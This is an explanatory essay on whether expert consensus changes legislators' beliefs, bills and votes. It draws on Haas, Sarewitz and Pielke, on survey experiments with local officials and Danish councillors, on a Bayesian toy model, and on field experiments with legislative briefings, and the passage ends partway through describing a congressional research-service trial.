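# Does expert consensus move legislators? The evidence from political science

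## What expert consensus is and how it could change a vote

Legislators regularly vote on questions that few of them are trained to judge, such as whether a chemical causes cancer or how quickly a fish stock is shrinking. For several decades political scientists have studied whether agreement among experts on such questions changes what legislators believe, which bills they write and how they vote. People concerned with artificial intelligence now ask this too. Researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous advanced AI could become, and some of the people asking hope that narrowing the disagreement would lead to legislation.

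Expert consensus is broad agreement among the researchers in a field on a specific claim. Researchers can agree that a cause is real, that a harm has a certain size, or that a remedy works, and agreement on one of these does not imply agreement on the others. Toxicologists might all accept that a solvent in drinking water causes cancer while their estimates of the number of cases differ a hundredfold. They may also have no professional opinion on whether a town should filter the water, dig new wells or ban the solvent, because that choice depends on engineering, economics and a judgement about who should pay.

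Arguments for climate policy can be divided in the same way. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) split one common argument for cutting emissions into steps: emissions warm the planet, warming makes extreme weather worse, so cutting emissions will reduce the damage from extreme weather. By his reading of the science at the time, researchers widely accepted that the planet had warmed, but weather records showed no clear rise in extremes, and specialists in natural hazards attributed the growing losses to where people build and how much they own. Climate scientists have since strengthened the evidence for parts of this argument, but a legislator who heard in 2004 that "the scientists agree" would have needed to ask which step they agreed on.

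Legislators also respond to perceived consensus, which is the share of experts they believe hold a view, whatever the true share is. If 95 percent of toxicologists accept the claim about the solvent but a senator thinks half of them do, the true figure cannot affect her vote directly until someone she trusts corrects her.

### Where agreement could matter in Congress

The US Congress has a House of 435 members and a Senate of 100, and both must pass the same text before a bill goes to the president. Members introduce well over ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress and usually enact a few hundred, so most bills are dropped long before a recorded vote.

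A problem first has to reach the agenda, the short list of matters that leaders and committees spend time on. Expert agreement that the cause is real and the harm is large could help by giving members a reason to choose this problem over others, but it competes with salience, the amount of attention an issue gets from voters and the press. Once members and their staff start drafting, agreement on a remedy matters more. It can supply the exposure limit, the deadline or the list of firms the law covers, even if every member made up their mind on the general question years ago.

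The bill then goes to a committee whose members specialise in its subject. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides which bills get a hearing, and most bills die without one. Experts testify at hearings, though committee members choose which experts to invite. Expert consensus may therefore affect a bill more by persuading the chair than by persuading fifty members who are not on the committee.

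A bill that gets through committee still needs time on the floor, where the whole chamber debates and votes. Leaders of the majority party largely control that schedule, and they seldom bring up a bill that most of their members oppose. In the Senate, a minority can also block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 votes on most legislation, though certain budget bills are exempt. The president can veto whatever passes, and Congress can override the veto only with two thirds of the votes in each chamber.

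A party with 53 united senators needs seven more from the other side to reach 60 votes. The votes that decide a contested bill usually belong to senators whose own party wants them to vote no. A roll-call vote records each legislator's position by name, so these senators' leaders and voters can see how they voted.

### A model of one vote

A toy calculation shows what this does to the influence of experts. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real legislator. Suppose that a legislator supports a bill when

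p·B + V + P > C

Here p is how likely the legislator thinks it is that the problem is real, and B is the value she places on fixing it. V is pressure from voters and P is pressure from her party, and either can be negative. C is the cost of the bill as she counts it. In this example, B is 10, C is 8 and V is 1, and a new expert consensus raises her p from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Party pressure | Left-hand side at p = 0.5 | Left-hand side at p = 0.9 | p she needs for a yes |
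|---|---|---|---|
| P = +1 | 7 (votes no) | 11 (votes yes) | above 0.6 |
| P = −4 | 2 (votes no) | 6 (votes no) | above 1.1, which is impossible |

The consensus adds 4 points in both rows. With a mildly friendly party, those 4 points are enough for her to vote yes. If the party is hostile, she would vote no even if she were certain the problem was real, because the left-hand side would be only 10 + 1 − 4 = 7. The last column comes from solving for p, which gives p > (C − V − P)/B.

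The formula assumes the bill will work. To include doubt about the remedy, we can multiply the first term by q, the probability she gives to the bill fixing the problem if the problem is real. With the friendly party, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the left-hand side is 4.5 + 1 + 1 = 6.5, and she votes no. She votes yes only if q is above two thirds. Near-unanimity about a cause can therefore fail to change a vote when experts disagree about the remedy.

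The model leaves out some important things. Its terms are not independent, because a consensus may, over years, change V by persuading voters or P by persuading party leaders. Many legislators also never make this calculation on most bills. Instead of studying the bill, they follow a trusted colleague, committee or party leader, a practice political scientists call cue-taking. Expert opinion then matters to the extent that it reached the person they follow.

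### Haas's thesis and its critics

The best-known case for the influence of experts comes from the study of international relations. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, described epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes and press governments for a common policy. His full definition also requires members to share values and standards for judging evidence, which makes it a stricter test than consensus. Haas calls economists as a whole a profession, but says Keynesian economists could form an epistemic community because they also share a policy project. So a poll showing that most researchers agree about a cause does not establish that they form an epistemic community.

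In Haas's account, decision makers turn to specialists when they face a technical problem they do not understand, often after a crisis has upset their routines, and cannot tell which policy would serve their own interests. The specialists explain causes and likely consequences, which rules out some options and helps the decision makers work out what they stand to gain or lose. Some specialists take posts in agencies and on advisory bodies, so their influence can outlast the crisis. In the vote model, Haas's experts can change B and V as well as p, because a legislator who learns that the solvent is in her own district's wells may recalculate both. Haas expected the effect to be greatest where governments regulate something for the first time and officials have no firm prior views.

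Haas hedged his argument more than later summaries tend to suggest. He noted that earlier studies of American science policy had found scientists' influence to be slight and short-lived at best. He conceded that countries had reacted differently to the same agreed evidence, which made it unclear how well consensus predicts what a government will do. Consensus can also work against action. In international commodity agreements, the experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. Congress is a hard case for his thesis because the theory concerns states coordinating with one another, and its decision makers are mostly officials and negotiators. When Haas sorted political actors by the beliefs they share, he put legislators opposite epistemic communities, among groups whose members have neither values nor causal beliefs in common.

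Sarewitz expects far less from agreement on facts. He argues that research on an environmental controversy often intensifies the dispute, because nature is complicated enough for each side to assemble credible facts that support its position. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". One of his examples is a 2001 paper in which the ecologists David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported that genes from engineered corn had spread into native Mexican maize. A crop geneticist dismissed the paper as worthless because of its laboratory methods. An ecologist who studies gene flow conceded that half of it was weak but thought the other half was well supported. Sarewitz attributes the difference to what each discipline looks for, and argues that conflict of interest isn't needed to explain it.

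He also cites David Collingridge and Colin Reeve (1986), among others, for the view that scientific facts cannot overcome a dispute over values and may harden it. Sarewitz takes from them, too, the idea that high certainty is easier to sustain when little is at stake. Once people can see who would win and lose from a decision, more institutions and disciplines examine the science, and the uncertainty grows. His evidence includes Yucca Mountain, the proposed site in Nevada for American nuclear waste. For over a decade, the accepted estimate was that 0.1 to 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock. Outside reviewers then pushed the Department of Energy to dig a tunnel and sample the rock directly, and seven outside experts arrived at a range of 1 to 30 millimetres. Congress went ahead, and in July 2002 President George W. Bush signed a resolution that let the department apply for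 a construction licence. Sarewitz attributes this to the concentration of power in the Republican party. That is too simple, since Democrats held a narrow Senate majority that summer, but he is right that legislators acted while scientific uncertainty was growing.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished decisions that facts can settle from decisions they cannot. In his thought experiment, as a reviewer for American Scientist retells it, the reader is in an auditorium with fifty other people when someone shouts that a tornado is coming, and the group must decide whether to go down to the basement. The same group then has to decide whether to permit abortion in its community. Everyone wants to survive the tornado, so the only open question is whether it is really coming, and a good forecast ends the discussion. In the model's terms, they share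 the same B and differ only over p. No forecast can settle the abortion decision, because they differ over B itself, and some would give it a minus sign. Smaller differences in B can also decide a vote. A legislator who values fixing the problem at 4 instead of 10 votes no even at complete certainty and with a friendly party, because 4 + 1 + 1 is only 6.

Pielke still sees a role for scientists in politics. *Devaluing Science*, Adler's (2007) review in the magazine The New Atlantis, explains that he wants some experts to act as honest brokers, who set out a wide range of options with their consequences and leave the choice to politicians. The economist David Pannell (2007), in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, summarized the lesson as "science can help resolve uncertainty but not conflicting values". He named climate change as an abortion-type issue that scientists often treat as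 a tornado-type one.

Haas and his critics disagree less than they first appear to. Haas accepts that politics decides when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into camps. Most of Sarewitz's cases are of that kind, so they are weak evidence about what happens when experts agree. Sarewitz's stronger point is that legislators often do not need experts to agree before they act. Congress passed the main American environmental laws of the late 1960s and early 1970s when scientists knew far less than they did in 2004, and he attributes those laws to a social and political consensus. The two sides still disagree about whether new knowledge can change what legislators take their interests to be, or only how they pursue interests they already had.

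### What legislators do with research

A legislator can use research without changing her mind. Pearson and Smith (2020), in *What does it mean to ‘use evidence’?*, credit the sociologist Carol Weiss with distinguishing three kinds of use, and the William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives working definitions. Instrumental use applies research directly to a decision, as when a committee writes into its bill the exposure limit that a scientific review recommended. Conceptual use is a change in how people think about a problem or its possible solutions that isn't tied to a particular decision. Symbolic use, which some writers call political or tactical, is citing research to defend a position held for other reasons.

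People who hope that consensus will produce laws usually have instrumental use in mind, which Weiss thought was rare. AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists the conditions instrumental use requires: a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear findings that arrive in time and do not conflict with strong political interests. She thought social research mostly had its effect slowly, as its concepts spread through the educated public and changed the terms in which people argued. She did not find this reassuring, because false generalisations spread this way as well as true ones.

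Congress may be less open to percolation than Weiss first supposed. For *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (1989), she interviewed committee staff and found that they used analysis primarily for political advantage. They also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues, and they gave it more weight when they knew the source and understood its political motives. She saw little sign that analysis led them to rethink a problem. By contrast, researchers writing for the William T. Grant Foundation, who followed federal policymakers over time, reported conceptual use where instrumental use is usually expected. Amara and colleagues surveyed 833 officials in government agencies and found all three uses, in proportions that varied a lot between policy areas. Some of the conflict probably comes from whom the researchers asked, since agency officials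 have less need than committee aides for analysis to use in political arguments. Self-reports are also unreliable here, because few people will say that they cite studies for show, and a slow change in one's own outlook is hard to notice.

### Why correlation misleads

If Congress legislated more often on issues where experts agreed, that would not show that the agreement caused the laws. Haas observed that decision makers sometimes seek expert advice to legitimize a policy they already want, and that they can also use statistics to justify a "wait and watch" policy that leaves the responsibility to somebody else later. A majority that has decided to act may commission an assessment, invite its contributors to testify and then pass a bill that the assessment did not cause. A majority that would rather not act may commission an equally good assessment to put off a decision until the next election.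 The first practice inflates the apparent effect of expert reports, the second hides whatever effect they have, and a count of reports and laws does not separate the two.

Sarewitz's argument suggests another reason consensus and legislation could be correlated even if no legislator ever read a report. If high stakes generate scientific disagreement, consensus will be more common on issues where little is at stake, and bills on those issues also pass more easily.

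Researchers therefore use several kinds of evidence, each with limits. A survey experiment randomly varies the messages people see in a questionnaire. It can show that hearing about a consensus changes what politicians say they believe (p in the model), but not whether they would vote differently with their party watching. A field experiment is a random test in real working conditions, such as sending a briefing to some legislative offices and not others. It can detect changes in what offices do, but researchers can randomise a briefing far more easily than twenty years of scientific agreement.

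Roll-call records cover real decisions, but only on the bills that leaders allowed to reach the floor, so they miss any influence that stopped a bill or rewrote it in committee. Interviews can cover those earlier stages, but they have the weaknesses of self-report. They are also hard to define terms for, because the National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) points out that researchers do not agree on what counts as "use" of science.

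Case studies can follow an idea from a scientific panel into the text of a law. Haas set a demanding standard for such studies, which requires researchers to identify the members of the expert network and their beliefs, trace what those members did and whom they influenced, name the outcomes that would otherwise have been likely, and test rival explanations. Cross (2013) found in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on epistemic communities focused narrowly on scientists and single cases, so few studies are likely to have met this standard in more than one setting. A single case cannot show how often experts fail, especially if the researcher picked it because the experts succeeded.

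Comparing countries helps show how institutions affect the response to expert evidence, because the science is roughly the same everywhere while the institutions differ. Haas cited studies of pesticides in which the United States and Britain, or the United States and Canada, reacted differently to the same expert evidence. The difference must come from something other than the science, but two countries differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely tell from a single comparison which difference mattered.

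## Do politicians change their views when told what experts think?

The most direct evidence comes from survey experiments in which researchers tell some politicians what experts have concluded and tell others nothing. Most of these experiments use local officials, who are more numerous than national legislators and easier to recruit.

Psychologists distinguish accuracy-motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach the right answer, from directional reasoning, in which they weigh it to keep a prior view or loyalty. A politician told what experts think has reasons for both. A mistake about the drinking water can hurt her constituents, but she also won office by taking positions, and voters may punish her for dropping them.

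### Lee's survey of American officials

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed 690 state and local policy makers in March 2018. Only about 12 percent were state legislators, and the two parties had almost equal shares. All of them read a short description of a policy and a common doubt about it. Some then read one more sentence, which reported that experts from several universities had examined the issue and concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified foods are safe to eat, or that "rent control does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing."

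Lee then measured perceived consensus by asking officials to guess what share of the relevant researchers accept the claim, choosing among five bands from "less than 20%" to "more than 80%". Officials also rated their support for needle exchanges, a GMO ban or rent control on a seven-point scale. The message contained no percentage, so officials who changed their view of the consensus had to infer it from one sentence.

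He analysed the answers in two ways. The between-person design compares officials who saw the message with officials who did not. In the before-and-after design, officials who had first answered without the message then read it and answered the same questions again. Comparing people with themselves removes a lot of noise, but the repeated questions opened with "In light of this information", which comes close to asking for a new answer, so the between-person figures are more trustworthy.

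| Issue | Rise in perceived consensus (between-person) | Shift in policy preference towards the experts (between-person) | Same shift (before-and-after) | Party gap in preference without the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchange | 10 | 4 (not significant) | 3 | 29, Democrats closer to the experts |
| GMO ban | 8 | 8 | 6 | 10, Republicans closer |
| Rent control | 14 | 9 | 5 | 29, Republicans closer |

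The numbers are hundredths of the full answer scale. A shift of 9 on rent control is about half a step on the seven-point scale, equivalent to half of the officials moving one step, for instance from "slightly support" to "neither". The 14-point shift in perceived consensus is a little over half a band, or roughly 11 percentage points in the guessed share of economists. Both effects are real but modest. On needle exchange, preferences shifted by about a seventh of the distance between the parties.

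Using the full scale, Lee found no significant difference between the parties in how far their preferences moved on any issue. If directional reasoning had dominated, Republicans should have resisted the message on needle exchange and Democrats the message on rent control. He also found no backlash in the before-and-after data. Officials who initially disagreed with the experts moved about as far as undecided ones, or slightly further.

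The party test is weaker than it sounds. Lee's online appendix explains that 45 percent of Democrats in the group without the message already gave needle exchange the strongest support the scale allowed, which can hide a difference between parties. When Lee recorded only whether each official sided with the experts, a difference appeared on rent control. With the message, opposition to it rose from about 49 to 70 percent among Republicans and from about 13 to 18 percent among Democrats. By Lee's suggested method, the message persuaded roughly 41 percent of the Republicans who were not already opposed and 6 percent of such Democrats. Lee reads these results as stronger evidence that directional motives operate alongside accuracy motives. His overall conclusion is more cautious, that the between-person comparison clearly supports accuracy motives and cannot rule out directional ones.

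He also cautions against applying the results to more contested issues or to national politicians. The officials who answered came from larger and more Democratic places than is typical, and they knew their answers would have no consequences.

### Rent control, for and against

Daniel Bergan, a communication scholar at Michigan State University, and three colleagues describe a larger effect in *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, a 2025 article on the political science site Good Authority. They gave each of 232 elected local officials, including mayors and school board members, strong or weak evidence on two of four policies. Conservatives tend to favour two of the policies, focused deterrence of crime and stand-your-ground laws, while liberals tend to favour the other two, cash assistance and rent control. The strong evidence came from several studies with large samples,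 while the weak evidence was a single small study or an anecdote, such as a news story about one cash programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and by more than a point for cash assistance and rent control. Weak evidence barely changed support. One point is equivalent to about 0.17 on Lee's scale, nearly twice his largest effect. These officials read summaries of actual research, while Lee's read one sentence, which may explain part of the difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample is small. If the researchers divided the officials evenly, about 58 people saw each message.

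In the rent control studies, the direction of the change in officials' views matters more than its size. Officials became more favourable to rent control in Bergan and colleagues' study and less favourable in Lee's. Each group had seen only evidence for the side it moved towards.

Both messages could still have been accurate. Lee's sentence concerned the overall supply of affordable housing. The Good Authority article doesn't quote the rent-control message, but research on rent control also covers other subjects, including whether tenants can stay in their homes. *Which factors affect public support for economic policies?* (Dolls, Schüle and Windsteiger, 2025) tested both kinds of fact on 18,000 people in Germany. Respondents who read about undesirable effects on prices and supply became less favourable to rent control, while those who read that it can prevent the displacement of poorer tenants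 became more favourable. Officials could respond in the same way, supporting or opposing rent control depending on which accurate fact they were told.

So these experiments do not show that officials follow expert consensus as such. Lee's design comes closer, because his message attributed a conclusion to a group of experts and he then measured what officials believed about the profession. But no group in his study read the same finding without attribution to experts, and none read about dissenters. A test would have to set a strong one-sided message against a broad consensus and see which one officials follow. Brade and Burdea (2026), in *Economists’ Narratives, Economic Literacy, and Support for Rent Control*, registered a trial in August that will address part of this problem by testing whether a signal that economists disagree weakens their influence on support for rent control.

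Larger experiments cast doubt on Bergan and colleagues' more hopeful interpretation that officials respond to the quality of evidence. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?*, a preprint on 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies, reports that most treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the claimed effect was large, good and bad evidence persuaded them equally.

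Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, reached much the same result with 1,713 American local officials, only 2.5 percent of them elected. They showed each official pairs of invented programmes and randomly varied fifteen features to estimate each one's effect separately. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Evidence from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group added 2.2 points, which was not significant, and raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2. Favourable political conditions added 8.9 points over unfavourable ones. The response rate was under one percent, so the officials who answered were probably unusually interested in evidence, which makes the small weight they gave to method more striking.

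The strong messages in Bergan's experiment may have differed from the weak ones in more than quality. For example, they may have made a bolder or broader claim, and the officials may have responded to that rather than to the quality. Spohn and colleagues also included one feature that resembles consensus, a report that another study had replicated the result. This report made no meaningful difference unless the replication found a larger effect than the original.

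### Danish councillors and the same table

The best-known evidence of directional reasoning among politicians comes from Denmark. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, invited all 2,445 of the country's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. Some saw a table of invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. At one school 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not, while at the other 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The smaller school did better, with 84 percent of parents satisfied against 77 percent at the larger one (the article gives 75 for the larger school), but councillors had to compare proportions to see this.

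When Danish councillors compared figures for two schools labelled A and B, about three quarters chose correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same figures labelled "public school" and "private school", and their views on contracting out public services, one of the main disputes in Danish local politics, affected their answers. Across this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84 to 98 percent answered correctly when the right answer suited their views, and 38 to 61 percent did when it was most at odds with them. The pattern was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. A sample of ordinary Danes showed a bias of about the same size.

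The researchers expected more evidence to help, and tested this with tables on rehabilitation after surgery that had one, three or five rows, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider did best, the gap in correct answers between the councillors most and least inclined to believe it grew from 28 points with one row to 50 with five. Most of that growth came from councillors who liked the answer getting better at finding it, while those who disliked it hardly changed. When the public provider did best, the gap also grew, but the increase was not statistically significant.

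In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan (2020) then tested whether having to explain themselves would make politicians more careful. Councillors saw a comparable table on elder care, and some were told beforehand that they would have to write an argument addressed to someone who thought the other provider was better. Earlier research on students and other members of the public had suggested that this reduces bias, and it seemed to do so among the Danish public. The gap between people who saw welcome figures and those who saw unwelcome ones fell from 51 points to 34, though the drop was only marginally significant. Among politicians, the gap rose from 35 points to 54.

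The rise came from councillors who had been in office for five years or more. Those elected the year before showed no such effect. The experienced councillors tended to base their written arguments on the figures when the figures suited them, and more often argued from other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when the figures didn't. In a separate test, politicians who expected to justify themselves spent about 21 percent longer looking at the information, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn to treat a demand for reasons as an invitation to defend a position. They call the comparison by experience exploratory.

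The politicians in the two articles appear to come from a single survey in late 2014, which the two teams partly shared. The articles are therefore not fully independent evidence, though researchers often cite them as separate confirmations.

Officials in other countries show a different bias, towards good news about development programmes. For *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank on policymakers, practitioners and researchers. Before seeing any results, the policymakers expected development programmes to work better than the other groups did, and were more certain of it, though they reported knowing less about the programmes. When participants saw the results of evaluations, they changed their views more in response to good news than to bad. They also paid little attention to confidence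 intervals, which show how precise an estimate is. Vivalt describes this habit in *Variance neglect*. On this evidence, officials would give less weight to expert agreement that a favoured programme fails than to agreement that it works.

### Why the results differ

The American and Danish results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Lee tested whether American officials moved towards the experts' view, while Baekgaard and colleagues tested whether Danish politicians read a table correctly and did not measure whether their general views on private provision changed afterwards. Two groups can both move 8 points towards the experts, remain as far apart as before, and still be more inclined to accept figures they like.

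The tasks also left different amounts of room for error. A Danish councillor who prefers public schools can see 107 satisfied parents at the public school and stop there, while one who prefers private schools has a reason to work out the percentages. Lee presented a plain conclusion with nothing to calculate. If this explains the different results, an agreed statement from experts has an advantage over a stack of separate studies because a legislator has fewer opportunities to misread it.

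Salience and party conflict probably matter too, but they do not explain everything. Danish parties have fought over contracting out for more than two decades, and Lee chose state and local debates. Yet the Danish politicians also misread figures on road maintenance, which the researchers had picked as a less politicised subject, and rent control divided Lee's officials by 29 points.

Prior knowledge is no better an explanation. Few of Lee's officials were novices with no view to defend. Between 69 and 94 percent of them, depending on the issue and the level of government, said they knew at least a little about the policy. Officials who know little can also be certain of their views, as Vivalt and Coville's policymakers were the least familiar with the programmes and the most certain about them.

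The need to defend an answer in front of others has the best support, because Christensen and Moynihan assigned it at random while keeping the table the same. It is also the condition that most resembles a legislature. Lee's officials answered privately, whereas a senator has to explain her vote to reporters, donors and an opponent at the next election, which is a reason to expect smaller effects in Congress than in Lee's survey. How much smaller is unknown, because officials face no consequences for their survey answers. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort et al. went further by measuring how much 764 Brazilian municipal officials would pay to learn the findings of rigorous evaluations. Researchers have since tested for changes in officials' behaviour as well.

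### How far should agreement move a doubtful legislator?

It is hard to say whether officials update too little without knowing how much they ought to. Bayes' rule gives the answer for someone who only wants to be right. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this from the experts if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of hearing it if the claim is false)

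Suppose the senator in the solvent example thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the solvent causes cancer, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose a toxicologist who studies the question gets the right answer three times in four. A "yes" from one toxicologist is three times as likely if the solvent is harmful (75 percent) as if it is safe (25 percent), so it should triple her odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent.

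If ten toxicologists all say yes and each has done separate research, the senator can multiply her odds by three for each of them. If all ten are relying on the same study, their agreement gives her no more evidence than one opinion would.

| What ten agreeing toxicologists rely on | Her odds are multiplied by | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|
| One shared study | 3 | 25% |
| Three separate studies | 27 | 75% |
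| Ten separate studies | 59,049 | over 99.9% |

Real experts are only partly independent, since they share textbooks, data and methods. A senator who knows this and moves only part of the way is reasoning correctly. Head counts can also mislead her. If ten toxicologists with separate evidence split 7 to 3, the three dissenters cancel three of the majority, and the remaining four multiply her odds by 81, which should bring her to 90 percent. Ten who agree unanimously but rely on only three studies should move her less.

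The same arithmetic applies to efforts to produce agreement. Suppose the ten judge separately, then meet and all sign a statement of the majority view. If the senator sees only the signed statement, she learns that at least six of them had leaned that way. That should make her about 84 percent confident in that view, well short of the 99.9 percent that ten separate judgements in agreement would justify. The meeting may have improved the experts' judgement, but their unanimity is weaker evidence for her than it seems.

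This assumes that she trusts toxicologists to report what they find. Suppose she believes that they would blame the solvent 95 percent of the time if it were harmful and 90 percent of the time if it were safe, because they dislike the chemical industry. One "yes" then raises her estimate from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. If she thinks they all share the bias, ten yeses hardly raise it further. To an observer she looks like a directional reasoner, although she has followed Bayes' rule.

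Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change might come from motivated reasoning, but might also come from disagreement about which sources are credible. Baekgaard and colleagues concede that their school and road results are open to a similar objection, since councillors may draw on their existing beliefs about private providers. They think this less likely because they told councillors to judge from the table alone, and because a Bayesian should find five rows of evidence more convincing than one.

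*The Fake News Effect* (2020) avoids this problem by giving people messages from which a Bayesian could infer nothing, so any systematic change in their beliefs must come from motivation. The experiment found such changes, so some directional reasoning exists. The Danish gaps can't show how much, though, because mistrust could produce part of them.

In theory, a different messenger should persuade a mistrustful senator more than additional experts would. Suppose a toxicologist employed by the solvent's manufacturer would say that it causes cancer 50 percent of the time if it does, and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't. If he says it does, her odds that he is right rise tenfold, which takes her probability from 10 percent to 53 percent.

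## Do briefings and research services change bills and votes?

Officials can answer a survey without acting on their answers, so political scientists have also run field experiments. They give research to some legislators and not others, then check public records such as cosponsorship, the list of members who have added their names to a colleague's bill.

### Briefings on sixteen veterans bills

In 2015 the political scientist Adam Zelizer interned for the bipartisan Veterans Caucus of an unnamed American state legislature. He briefed 76 of the 99 members of the lower house, nearly all in person and one at a time. He published the results in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) and described them at greater length in his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018).

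The experiment covered sixteen veterans bills, almost all that members proposed that session. Each member's briefing dealt with four of them, drawn at random, so Zelizer could compare what the member did on those four with what the same member did on the other twelve. He gave members a one-page sheet for each bill that set out the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. One sheet explained that officer-training courses counted toward the credit-hour limit on a state scholarship, and that exempting them would cost the state more than $200,000 a year. He told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

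Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others. The difference of 5.4 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6) amounts to about 16 extra cosponsorships from 304 bill briefings. Zelizer describes this as a rise of 60 percent, but his statement that lack of information influences 40 percent of cosponsorship decisions is misleading. Roughly 40 percent of the cosponsorships on briefed bills would not have happened without the briefing, but the briefings changed only about one decision in twenty.

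Briefings mostly moved members who were already inclined to agree with the bill's sponsor. Zelizer measured this by how many of the sponsor's other bills a member had cosponsored. Briefings raised cosponsorship from about 5 to 11 percent among members with an average score, but hardly changed it among members with low scores. He concludes that information polarised the legislature, because it helped likely supporters act on their leanings and won over few others. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main effect, because the pattern was statistically significant only when he scored members on the session in which he gave the briefings, and the briefings could have affected those scores.

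Only six of the sixteen bills reached the floor, and only one of the six drew any votes against it. That bill had a drafting error serious enough to draw in powerful lobbyists, and the members Zelizer briefed on it heard about the error. His percentages imply that 16 of those 21 members voted yes, compared with 51 of the other 55. The gap is statistically significant on a one-sided test, though Zelizer warns that he chose to focus on this bill after seeing what happened. He finds it reassuring that legislators consider whether a proposal is sound. But an amendment had removed the error before the vote, so some of the briefed members may have withheld support because of a flaw that no longer existed.

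The flawed bill also accounts for 56 of the 115 cosponsorships in the experiment. For the other fifteen bills, the same calculation gives a cosponsorship rate of about 10 percent with a briefing and under 4 percent without one, so the effect of favourable briefings on ordinary bills was larger than the headline figure.

Zelizer considered whether the briefings had merely made members aware that the bills existed. If so, they should have mattered less for bills that reached the floor, since all members hear about those. He found effects of 5.8 points for those bills and 5.2 for the rest. This is some evidence against that explanation, although with so few bills the comparison could miss a sizeable difference.

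The legislature was also unusually short of information about veterans. It had no standing committee on the subject, and none of its 579 registered lobbyists represented a veterans group. After it abolished a joint committee on veterans' affairs, the median House member's cosponsorship of veterans bills fell from 12.5 to 4.7 percent. A one-page sheet probably adds less in Congress, where members have specialised committees, larger staffs and many lobbyists competing to inform them.

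In a separate experiment, a caucus of first-term members from both parties discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Support for those bills rose, especially among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Zelizer isn't sure why discussion influenced members across party lines when his briefings had mainly influenced the like-minded. He suggests that members are normally less likely to support a bill because it comes from the other party, and that discussion nearly removed this effect.

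### The same facts from an advocate

A rational member should have given a veterans' advocate's briefing less weight than a neutral one, because the advocate would have urged support for these bills whatever their merits. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether members did so in the same legislature in 2016. They randomly assigned 29 members to briefings from a caucus staffer and 24 to briefings from a disabled veteran who led a fundraising group and hosted a public-access television show. Another 28 members got neither. The staffer and the advocate gave the same policy information.

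Members assigned to the advocate cosponsored bills no more often than the control group. Those assigned to the staffer had a cosponsorship rate more than 10 percentage points higher, but the staffer's briefings happened to cover two popular bills unusually often. After correcting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated the staffer's effect at about 4 points, close to Zelizer's result the year before.

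The other three experiments took place between 2016 and 2018 in a northeastern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. A college's in-house lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association, emailed legislators research on funding for higher education and asked them to tweet their support. The research had no detectable effect. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted about the programme.

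Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff are more credible than outsiders. This is plausible, but only the 2016 experiment compared the two directly, and it had one staffer and one advocate. The staffer was Zelizer himself, as in 2015, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of his position from that of his skill at briefing. Information may not be the main thing a lobbyist provides. Camp and colleagues cite another team who found that lobbyists could change legislators' positions by taking their aides to dinner, but not by lobbying the aides in the capitol.

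Scientists who visit a legislature may look like staffers if they explain the evidence, or like advocates if they press for a bill. The best-known service that connects researchers with Congress trains its volunteers only to explain the evidence.

### Research help for congressional offices

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration is a service run from Pennsylvania State University. Its staff ask a congressional office what it is working on and what it needs to know. They then find researchers in the right field, coach them on lobbying rules, and arrange meetings. An office might ask for a fact sheet, a witness for a hearing, or comments on a bill's wording.

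Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, tested the service on child and family policy in the 116th Congress (2019–2020). They randomly assigned 96 offices to receive either the service or publicly available research materials, and 226 researchers to either take part in the service or receive ordinary training. In the first six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on the subject, 108 of which contained language about research evidence.

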